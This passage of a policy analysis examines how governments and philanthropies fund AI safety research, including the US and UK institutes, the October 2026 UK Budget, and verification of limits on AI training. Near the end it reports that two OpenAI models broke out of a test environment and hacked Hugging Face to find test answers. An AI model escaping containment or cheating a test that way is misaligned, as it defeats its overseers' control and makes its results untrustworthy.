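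NIST could also pay for more of the work itself. IFP puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and says NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. The $84 million version would use about 11% of that flexible money. The institute's small budget therefore reflects the priorities of NIST and the Commerce Department as well as those of Congress.

NIST did fund other AI work. In December 2025 it announced two centres run by the non-profit MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) says they will "drive U.S. competitiveness and AI adoption in key sectors". CyberScoop put the cost at $20 million, twice the institute's annual appropriation, though the annual amounts could be similar if the money covers several years.

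The manufacturing centre aims to speed up the development and adoption of AI agents in factories, according to NIST. It is not a safety programme, while the infrastructure centre does protective work, but both have the same economic justification. Deputy Commerce Secretary Paul Dabbar spoke of using AI to "increase the competitiveness of our manufacturers" when he announced the award, NIST reported. So within one agency, in the same years, the economic argument attracted money for adoption and defence at least as easily as for testing.

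### The bill to put the institute into law

The institute's supporters have wanted a permanent legal basis for it since at least early 2025, when Brookings asked Congress for one. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would provide one, at the same meeting where it approved the workforce and computing bills. The 16 June draft of the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

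Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum, according to Roll Call. Even if Congress authorised $100 million, it could still appropriate $10 million.

The draft would give the institute access and hiring authority it lacks. The director would take part in the White House's discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The institute could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift that cap, then withdrew it. The Commerce Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the institute's budget, its goals and how it measured its results.

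The bill would also keep testing voluntary and give the institute no power to regulate or enforce. Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the institute. For example, if a developer gave the institute documents showing that its model can help make a biological weapon, a state regulator that wanted to limit the model would have to find evidence elsewhere. It is unclear whether the clause would also cover the institute's own test results, which depend on the company's cooperation.

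The practical argument for this clause is that a company will probably let the institute see more if it knows regulators cannot use its documents. This fits the earlier model of a developer deciding whether to buy a test, in which more developers are willing to take one when failing would do them less harm. But measurement is valuable partly because lawmakers and regulators can act on the results, and the clause would make that harder in exchange for better access.

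The draft leaves room for research on limits in one place, where it lists "hardware security mechanisms" among the topics for voluntary standards. That term could cover the chip controls that Matheny proposed in 2023, but it could also cover ordinary protection against theft, which chip companies would find much easier to support.

All the new duties would end five years after the bill became law. The bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate.

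### Whether the new framing saved the testing

Supporters can argue that the change of language saved the institute. Soon after the renaming, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and credited support from both parties. Later events partly support his view. The institute has tested more companies' models, the president has asked for a larger budget, and no member of the House committee voted against making it permanent. If the administration would have closed a body with "safety" in its name, the framing preserved the entire $10 million.

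The evidence for that assumption is weak. The institute narrowly escaped large cuts in early 2025, while it still had its original name, and in May officials were planning a new name that kept the word "safety". They had also kept the security testing that began under Biden. The administration seems to have valued the testing itself and might have paid for it under either name.

The directors' short tenures, the informal reporting line and above all the missing reports support the view that the institute lost its purpose. Carvão argued in July 2025 that the new name itself marked a turn away from public accountability. Accountability did suffer, but the reports stopped almost exactly a year after the renaming, following an order about cybersecurity. The institute had published under the economic framing without apparent difficulty, at least when the results concerned Chinese models or flaws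 that an American company had already fixed.

The new framing also did not take money from work on restraint, because the institute had hardly any. Its founders gave it no power to limit companies, and by January 2025 its only work on restraint was one objective in draft voluntary guidance. The composition effect appears within measurement work, which shifted from a wide range of harms to a few security threats and from American models towards foreign ones. Nobody has published a breakdown of spending that shows how large the shift was.

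The loss of public access to the institute's test results in 2026 matters more for safety than the institute's name. Government officials can still see the results and act on them, but companies, legislators and researchers outside the government cannot. The House bill would not reverse this. Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to, and the institute has had no permanent director since July.

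## The UK institute and the October 2026 spending package

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the American one, to study risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the extreme possibility of people losing control of AI. Its first evaluations covered models' usefulness to attackers, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and loss of control. The institute depended on developers' cooperation and had no power to keep a model off the market.

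### A new name and a promise of continuity

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives economic reasons alongside the security ones. Kyle said the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and the government predicted that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. That day the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, to explore uses of AI in public services.

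Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". But according to the same release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start", which plays down how broad the 2023 remit was.

The research agenda the institute published in May 2025 and the grants it has offered allow a fuller test of Kyle's promise.

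| Area | Before the renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to society | Bias, misinformation and other social harms | No focus on bias, but research on society's resilience and on how AI influences people |
| Misuse | Biological, chemical and cyber | The same, plus crime |
| Loss of control | In the remit and the first evaluations | Research on autonomous systems, control and alignment |
| Largest grant scheme for outside researchers | Systemic safety, £8.5 million | Alignment Project, about £15 million at launch |

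Kyle was wrong about bias and broadly right about the rest. The institute increased its funding for work on loss of control, although its new name might have suggested that it would drop the subject, which is stranger than cyberattacks and less related to national security as governments usually understand it. The Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, pays outside researchers to find ways to make AI systems act as people intend and to contain systems that might not.

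The government shares the Alignment Project's costs with foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Companies want the results because customers will pay for a system that does what they ask, so part of the work is capability-enabling. Some of the work is probably still additional, because a mathematical theory of when one AI system can reliably supervise another may take years to produce anything, and rivals could use it freely. The project aims to make powerful systems safe enough to use, so it isn't a restraint programme. However, a run of failed projects would be an argument for restraint, because it would suggest that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

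Figures for the institute's budget are harder to compare. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, but this was a starting sum, not an annual budget. By November 2026 the institute was receiving roughly £60 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison with its US counterpart. These figures don't show whether annual funding rose after the renaming, but they don't suggest that the government was winding the institute down.

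Ministers also began to use the institute to attract investment. In a speech at Bloomberg's London offices in early 2026, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told businesses that Britain does not burden them with "unnecessary red tape" and has the "huge advantage" of the institute's expertise. This pitch presents both light regulation and good testing as reasons to invest in Britain, so the institute would undermine the first if it recommended heavy regulation.

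### What the Treasury announced

The largest test of the growth argument came in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, made AI a theme of his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, justifies even the security spending on economic grounds. It argues that the country will realise AI's economic opportunities only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It also says the security money will give investors confidence and "help drive adoption".

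The Treasury listed four security programmes, worth £415 million in total:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against priority pathogens.
- £120 million more for the UK institute, for testing, research and technical standards.
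- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to find weaknesses in the networks of critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences. It includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security firms.

Press reports describe the rest of the package. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) both list money for the government's investments in AI companies, a chip design academy and local partnerships. *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (EconoTimes, 2026) also mentions a £15 million prize, initially for uses of AI in health, and says the government gave no single total.

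| Programme | £ million | Class of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Protective |
| UK institute | 120 | Measuring |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | Measuring |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Protective |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | 60 | None |
| Sovereign AI's research procurement scheme | 60 | None |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | None |
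| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 | None |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | None |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | None |
| **Total** | **621** | |

Security therefore accounts for 67% of the itemised money. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will affect jobs, without explaining whether this overlaps with the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. If the jobs funding is separate and lasts three years, the total rises to £651 million and security's share falls to 64%. A planned cyber security centre in Manchester has no published price.

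The last six programmes mainly support companies, skills and economic research, not safety. If each had to be given a safety class, it would be capability-enabling, which would put 33% of the package in that class. Two of them could arguably count, at least in part, as measuring work. The AI Economics Institute will track how AI affects employment, and security testing for AI agents was one of four topics in the procurement scheme's first competitions. If the economics institute counted in full and a quarter of the new procurement money went on security testing, measuring work would rise from £190 million to £228 million, or from 31% to 37% of the package.

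### Reclassifying the disputed lines

In the table, 54% of the £415 million for security goes to protective work, 46% to measuring work, and none to restraint. Several of these choices are open to dispute.

The vulnerability centre could be classed as either measuring or protective. The table lists it as measuring because finding weak points in a network is a form of testing. But the centre will test the networks of hospitals and power companies, not AI models, and its purpose is to defend those networks. If it is classed as protective, the UK institute is the only measuring programme left.

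The Biosecurity Lab could belong in the capability-enabling class. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its initial tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The second task could make AI more useful to drug companies whether or not an outbreak happens. Similarly, the Cyber Shield's challenge fund will help British firms develop products to sell.

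The institute's work on technical standards, which the Treasury wants "to ensure risks are mitigated", is the best candidate for work that restrains developers. A standard could set out which test results should stop a developer from releasing a model. The Treasury published no breakdown of the £120 million, so the last row below is based on the very generous assumption that half of it pays for such work.

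| Treatment of disputed lines | Capability-enabling | Protective | Measuring | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0% | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Vulnerability centre is protective | 0% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Biosecurity Lab is capability-enabling | 24% | 30% | 46% | 0% |
| Biosecurity Lab and challenge fund are capability-enabling | 30% | 24% | 46% | 0% |
| Half of the institute's money is for restraint | 0% | 54% | 31% | 14% |

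The split between protection and measurement depends heavily on these judgements. Restraint's share depends only on what the institute does with its own money.

On Budget day Healey added two more security programmes, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). One provides £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools, which is clearly protective. The other is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Most of that £40 million will probably fund monitoring and protection, since the unit will act after something has gone wrong and will not decide which agents companies may deploy. But a government that wanted to limit AI agents would need a way to detect violations, and the unit could provide one.

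These additions bring the security money to £479 million. If all of the new unit's money and half of the institute's £120 million counted as restraint, restraint would receive £100 million, or 21%. That is about the highest figure the published descriptions could support, and the lowest is still zero. Reaching the higher figure requires treating a response team as a limit on deployment.

Koopman puts the full package at more than £700 million, but the itemised programmes now add up to £685 million. The unexplained £10 million a year would account for the difference if it ran for three years, but the Treasury may have counted something else.

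### Security spending that buys AI

The original £415 million can also be grouped by what each programme does with AI. The Biosecurity Lab, the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre will use AI as a tool, and together they receive £230 million, or 55%. The institute, which tests AI, gets 29%. The remaining 16% goes to biological monitoring and medical countermeasures.

More than half of the security money will therefore increase the use of AI. The Treasury also plans to explore a regulatory "sandbox", a scheme for testing products under supervision, to support the deployment of AI agents for cyber security. Stan points out that the Treasury did not say how far the new cyber tools will act without human oversight.

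This supports the critics' suspicion that an economic framing favours safety work that also creates customers for the technology. But the case for bringing protection forward applies here too, since attackers also have AI. Stan reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC in October that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown security flaws in public sector systems.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

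The Biosecurity Lab will receive up to twice as much support from AI companies as from the government. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research.

The lab can spend the credits only on the companies' own services, not on paying a biologist or equipping a laboratory, so the government's £100 million has to cover most of its other needs. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value. If running the models cost half the price customers pay, £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £100 million.

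Adding the credits at face value raises the security total from £415 million to £615 million. Biosecurity's share rises from 40% to 59%, and the institute's falls from 29% to 20%. Companies can therefore change the mix of a country's safety work, without any minister deciding on it, by offering more help to one programme than to another. Nobody has announced a comparable gift for research on limiting what these companies may build.

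The arrangement also gives the government a stake in the companies' most capable models. If the institute found that one of these models gave dangerous help with pathogens, restricting it could interrupt work at the government's own lab. The conflict is manageable, because a limit on public release could exempt a small group of approved scientists, and the lab is not responsible for judging whether the models are safe to sell. The Cabinet Office does plan for the lab to inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI, but those rules would limit the medicines, not the AI systems used to design them.

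### Two reasons for the same money

The package is good evidence that a growth argument does not always push safety aside. The Treasury presented it as a plan for growth, yet security received twice as much as company support, skills and economic research combined. The institute's £120 million equals the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund and the procurement scheme combined, and is about two years of the institute's funding. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, if the Associated Press's comparison did not already include the new money.

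It is harder to say whether the growth argument led to the funding. Ministers had strong security reasons to act that month. On 12 October the Cabinet Office, jointly with the institute, issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which promised protection from increasingly powerful AI. In the week before the Treasury's announcement, flaws in widely used web software took government websites across Europe offline. After that, the chancellor might have paid for cyber defences without any promise of growth.

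The government also changed its stated reason for the spending within five weeks. At the end of November, Downing Street described the Budget as putting another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. With the Budget-day additions, the security programmes total £479 million, so the £500 million appears to be the same money, rounded up. Downing Street now said the spending was to keep people safe and didn't mention investors' confidence. If a government can give either reason for the same programmes, the public framing may reflect the audience more than how officials divided the budget.

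### The institute's letter to the prime minister

In a letter dated 29 November, a month after the Budget, the institute's directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems. The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request.

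This warning was awkward for a government that had just promised to spread AI through every part of the economy. If nobody can show that safety methods will work on stronger models, confidence in those models may be misplaced, and spending to speed up their adoption may increase the danger. Ministers had justified the institute's budget on the grounds of growth, but its directors still put the warning in writing, and the prime minister wanted people to read it. At the time, the US institute had not published a model review for about five months.

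Burnham used the warning the same day. Self reports in *Burnham* (2026) that he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" because it could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), by the Prime Minister's Office, he wants its members to respond by agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

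He proposed four guardrails for the agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails involve measurement, and the fourth is mostly protective. Only the first could amount to restraint. Taken literally, it would rule out any system that people could not monitor and stop, even a profitable and useful one. Burnham did not propose a penalty for building such a system or name anyone who would decide whether a developer had done so. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

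Burnham's change of emphasis cannot be attributed to the institute alone. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with help from AI tools. The institute had also reached its conclusions with money from earlier budgets, not the October package. Still, these events support one of the advocates' better arguments. Once a government pays for competent testing, it may learn things that make limits look necessary, whatever reason it gave for the funding.

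### From a warning to a workable limit

Turning Burnham's principle into a rule would take much more research. Suppose a company lets AI agents design, run and judge its training experiments, while one engineer approves a summary each evening. A human is in control only if the engineer could notice a harmful change and reverse it in time. A regulator would need a test for that, a way to inspect the company's records without exposing its secrets, and rules for what happens when a company fails. The institute's expertise is mainly in designing tests.

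No programme in the October package has this as its stated purpose, although funding one could take little money. One per cent of the £415 million for security would be £4.15 million, enough for about 20 grants of £200,000, the maximum in the first round of the institute's systemic safety scheme. The institute may already be doing some of this work under another name.

Spending figures can also understate a government's interest in restraint, because laws cost little to write. Healey's Budget included a promise to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology "at source". The consultation has no line in the spending package, but it could lead to the kind of duty on software companies that the Biden administration proposed and Congress never passed. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential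 services, data centres and managed IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But its duties fall mainly on organisations that run important systems, and it would not limit which AI models a developer may train or sell.

The next evidence should come from the institute, which Burnham has promised will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the standards specify which findings should halt a training run or a release, the institute will have used a budget meant for measurement to produce research on restraint. If they cover only how to test models and report incidents, governments could adopt them all without agreeing to any limit on training or release.

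## Who pays for research on limits, and what else could explain the gap

Burnham's principle that humans must keep control of AI can restrain a company only if somebody can check whether the company follows it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for such checks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter's aim to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and defines pacing as influencing when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can verify that the other keeps to them.

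### What the research consists of

Researchers have to work out how to verify a limit, where to set it, and how to write an agreement that rivals can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. Some are built into AI chips, some use equipment outside the chips, such as taps on a data centre's network and sensors that estimate how much computing is going on, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers.

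One of the methods it covers, partial re-execution, could work as follows. A company records a training run and declares the code and data it used. An inspector picks segments of the run at random, repeats them and compares the results. If the company misreported a fraction f of the segments and the inspector repeats k of them, then

chance of catching a false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method fails if the company does its forbidden training in an undeclared data centre, so inspectors also need to know where the chips are.

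Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, wants researchers to build a system that locates a chip by timing its replies to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. Longview also wants prototypes of chips that slow down without a valid licence.

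Verification is useful only if there is a limit to check against. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Companies have begun to suggest figures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if Congress adopted those figures, researchers would still have to establish which test results indicate a danger of that size.

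Agreements between rivals are harder still, because the inspector does not control the system. Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI, makes this point in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example that one government might want another to prove that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Longview expects hardware checks to work best against countries that would cheat only if they could avoid detection. A country willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat the checks.

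The field is young; Amodo dates it to a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht wrote that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that when policymakers wanted to adopt it, they would adopt a flawed version if researchers had not yet developed a better one.

### Who pays for it

The clearest examples of funding for this work come from philanthropy. Longview's 2025 call for proposals offered $2–10 million for chip-based verification. Longview also considered spending $2–10 million to start an organisation that would build a tamper-resistant processor able to enforce many rules on a chip. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held a grant round for similar technology in 2024, according to Granted AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its *Request for Proposals* in January 2026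 but expected its total giving on AI governance to grow that year. Governance includes much besides limits, so only part of that money would count as funding for restraint.

Longview judged proposals by how much they could reduce catastrophic risks, which means w = 0 in the earlier scoring rule. It still mentioned a commercial benefit, because the same hardware could protect a company's models from theft and AI companies were already hiring people to work on it.

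The nearest large programme from a public funder is Scaling Trust, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, an acronym it shares with the American institute for AI assistants). The programme has £49.8 million and awards grants of £100,000 to £3 million. It pays for tools that let AI agents deal securely with strangers' agents, and for research that turns evidence of security into mathematical guarantees. Some of those guarantees might later help countries check an agreement. But the goal stated in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is for agents to act reliably for their users and make possible "economically and socially valuable interactions", so most of the programme is capability-enabling or protective.

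No government publishes a total for AI safety spending, but a few other programmes give a sense of scale. The AI Security Institute has increased funding for its Alignment Project from about £15 million to £27 million and chosen the first 60 projects. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made in 2025 to a single safety research group. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists that supports independent evaluations, among other things.

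| Programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Longview's call on chips | $2–10 million | Verification and enforcement |
| Longview's possible new organisation | Up to $10 million | Verification and enforcement |
| Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Secure AI agents |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Making AI act as people intend |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | General safety research |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Evaluations and other safety research |

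At about $1.30 to the pound, Longview's two items make up between 1% and 13% of the total. Adding the £415 million for security in the UK's October package would reduce the upper figure to about 3%. These shares are rough because the programmes cover different periods and the list leaves out companies' own safety teams and most governance grants. Even at their maximum of $20 million, the two items would equal only 0.6% of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, which CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts at about $3.3 billion.

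Equipment costs cannot explain the shortage of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating advanced AI would need only 128 to 512 top chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. The memo proposes $67–155 million a year for an enlarged US institute, but mostly for testing, emergency assessments and research on reliability. The Institute for Progress addresses verification more directly, proposing a consortium led by the US institute and industry to build and deploy the technology.

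### A precedent in nuclear test detection

Governments have paid generously for research on limits when they wanted a limit themselves. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. American officials soon doubted whether anyone could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research programme, and in 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started Project Vela. Federal funding for seismology, until then a small academic field, rose about thirtyfold within a few years.

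One branch of the project, Vela Hotel, built satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and the atmosphere. Another, Vela Sierra, developed ground instruments to detect explosions at high altitude. Vela Uniform, which dealt with underground tests, helped equip about 120 seismic stations around the world with standard instruments and also paid for explosions to study. In 1964 scientists set off a 5.3-kiloton device in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later they exploded a much smaller one in the cavity left by the first. The cavity made the second explosion's seismic signal about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. That showed how a country might hide a test, and therefore how sensitive a monitoring network had to be.

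Seismologists also learned to convert a limit on explosive power into something they could measure from abroad. For hard rock in a geologically stable region, the relationship is roughly

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive power in kilotons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit of 150 kilotons, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 6.1. The constant 4.45 depends on the local geology, and an error of 0.35 in it changes the estimated power by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. This mattered in the 1980s, when American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and some seismologists replied that the officials had not allowed enough for the difference between Soviet rock and the rock in Nevada.

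Vela made test bans easier to check, but it didn't produce them on its own. Its first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

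Security was only part of the reason the programme could get funding. Presidents were already negotiating the limit and needed to know whether they could enforce it. The military wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty. The research also appealed to both supporters and opponents of a ban at home, since supporters hoped to show that monitors would catch cheating and opponents hoped to show that they wouldn't. The weapons laboratories disliked the idea of a complete ban, but no large consumer industry stood to lose sales.

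AI verification has some of these advantages. It could reveal what a rival country's data centres are doing, and people who doubt that a slowdown is enforceable have as much reason to test the idea as people who want one. But no government has yet negotiated a treaty that requires verification, and such a treaty would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States.

### Reasons for funding that do not depend on competitiveness

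Governments can also justify safety research by comparing its cost with the harm it might prevent. RAND's 2026 study *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* does this for a $10 billion national programme. The study uses break-even analysis to examine whether such a programme could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the abstract on the public debate site Society Speaks (*Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid*, 2026).

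A break-even analysis calculates how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost. In its simplest form, let C be the cost, p the probability of a disaster and L the loss it would cause. Let B be any other benefit, such as faster adoption of AI, and r the fraction of the expected loss that the research prevents. The programme is worth funding if

r > (C − B) / (pL).

Suppose the only benefit of a $10 billion research programme is to reduce a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the programme has to prevent at least 10% of it to break even. If the chance of the loss is only 1%, the programme would have to remove the whole risk. If the research also brings $5 billion in other benefits, the required reduction in the first case falls from 10% to 5%.

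People who disagree about the danger can use this method, because each can enter their own probability and judge whether the required reduction is realistic. It also doesn't depend on any claim about national leadership, since research can pass the test even if B is zero. But a favourable result for the whole programme does not mean that every project in it is worthwhile or that the mix is right. An analyst would have to test restraint separately. With the same expected loss of $100 billion, a $50 million project on verification would pay for itself if it prevented 0.05% of that loss.

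RAND had explored a similar cost-benefit logic in October 2025 for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks. Its researchers also use the competitive argument. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

Market failure is another reason. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, Aaron Dorshow describes assurance research as a collective good that companies will not supply quickly enough. Competition pushes them to spend on more advanced models, and the research is difficult even for willing companies. Dorshow thinks philanthropy is too limited to fill the gap. He cites the National Institutes of Health as evidence that public research money can increase the number of patents without crowding out private investment. That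 comparison fits research on restraint poorly, because a good rule for switching off a model is unlikely to be patented.

*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, also argues that commercial incentives leave some research underfunded. It recommends that the government prioritise research that companies have no commercial reason to do or publish, and research that helps officials make and carry out policy. Research on how to locate chips abroad would meet both criteria.

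The market-failure argument should be strongest for research on limits, since a company may lose money if that research succeeds. Yet both organisations apply the argument mainly to other work. Dorshow wants better interpretability, robustness and alignment, partly to allow "widespread adoption of high-risk AI applications". CNAS's summary lists reliability, standards, biotechnology and computing for universities among its priorities, and ties them to American leadership. Avoiding the language of competitiveness therefore doesn't guarantee funding for research on limits.

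### Other explanations for the gap

Each possible explanation for the scarcity of restraint funding predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern in funding for restraint |
|---|---|
| Economic framing | It falls in programmes that adopt the framing, compared with similar ones that do not |
| Change of government | It changes in many programmes at about the same date, whatever their justification |
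| Company lobbying | It is scarcest where limits would cost companies most, even in programmes justified by security |
| Public incidents | It rises after a visible failure, under any framing |
| Limits are the work of regulators | It is scarce in every research budget, while limits appear in laws |

The American Action Forum notes that the Biden and Trump administrations had different priorities but both relied mainly on executive orders, voluntary guidelines and agency guidance, which can change with each election. Such measures are a poor basis for research that takes a decade. But restraint research was already scarce under Biden, when neither NSF's safety programme nor the US institute made it a priority, so the change of president cannot explain the original gap.

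Trump's second term also shows that a government's actions can differ from its language. His administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, but by late July 2026 it had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, according to Fortune, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Control of Congress will change in January 2027, which offers a better test. If funding for restraint then rises in many programmes whose stated purposes haven't changed, politics would be a better explanation than framing.

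Evidence of company lobbying is stronger for laws than for research budgets. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies".

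However, Anthropic has also asked for a limit that would affect its own work. Its chief executive proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the limits to be very costly. A legal wait would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which makes it easier for one company to accept.

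These episodes suggest that companies care most about the details of binding rules. Research on verification has little effect on them until a government uses it, so they have less reason to oppose it, and there is no direct evidence here that they have opposed it. Lobbying could still reduce funding for this research indirectly, because officials who do not expect a limit to become law have little reason to study how to enforce it.

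On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a test. Dorshow used the incident to ask Congress for research money. But in a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, and did not ask for research funding.

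Senators responded with bills. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three by mid-September, including a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None had a date for a vote. In Britain, most of the new money after that autumn's incidents went to protection and testing. Incidents therefore seem to increase demand for limits, and for safety money in general, but to do little for research on how limits would work.

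The remaining explanation is that governments usually set limits by passing laws and do not think of them as research. This fits much of the evidence, since lawmakers restrained car makers and software companies with laws, and NSF left limits out of even its dedicated safety programme.

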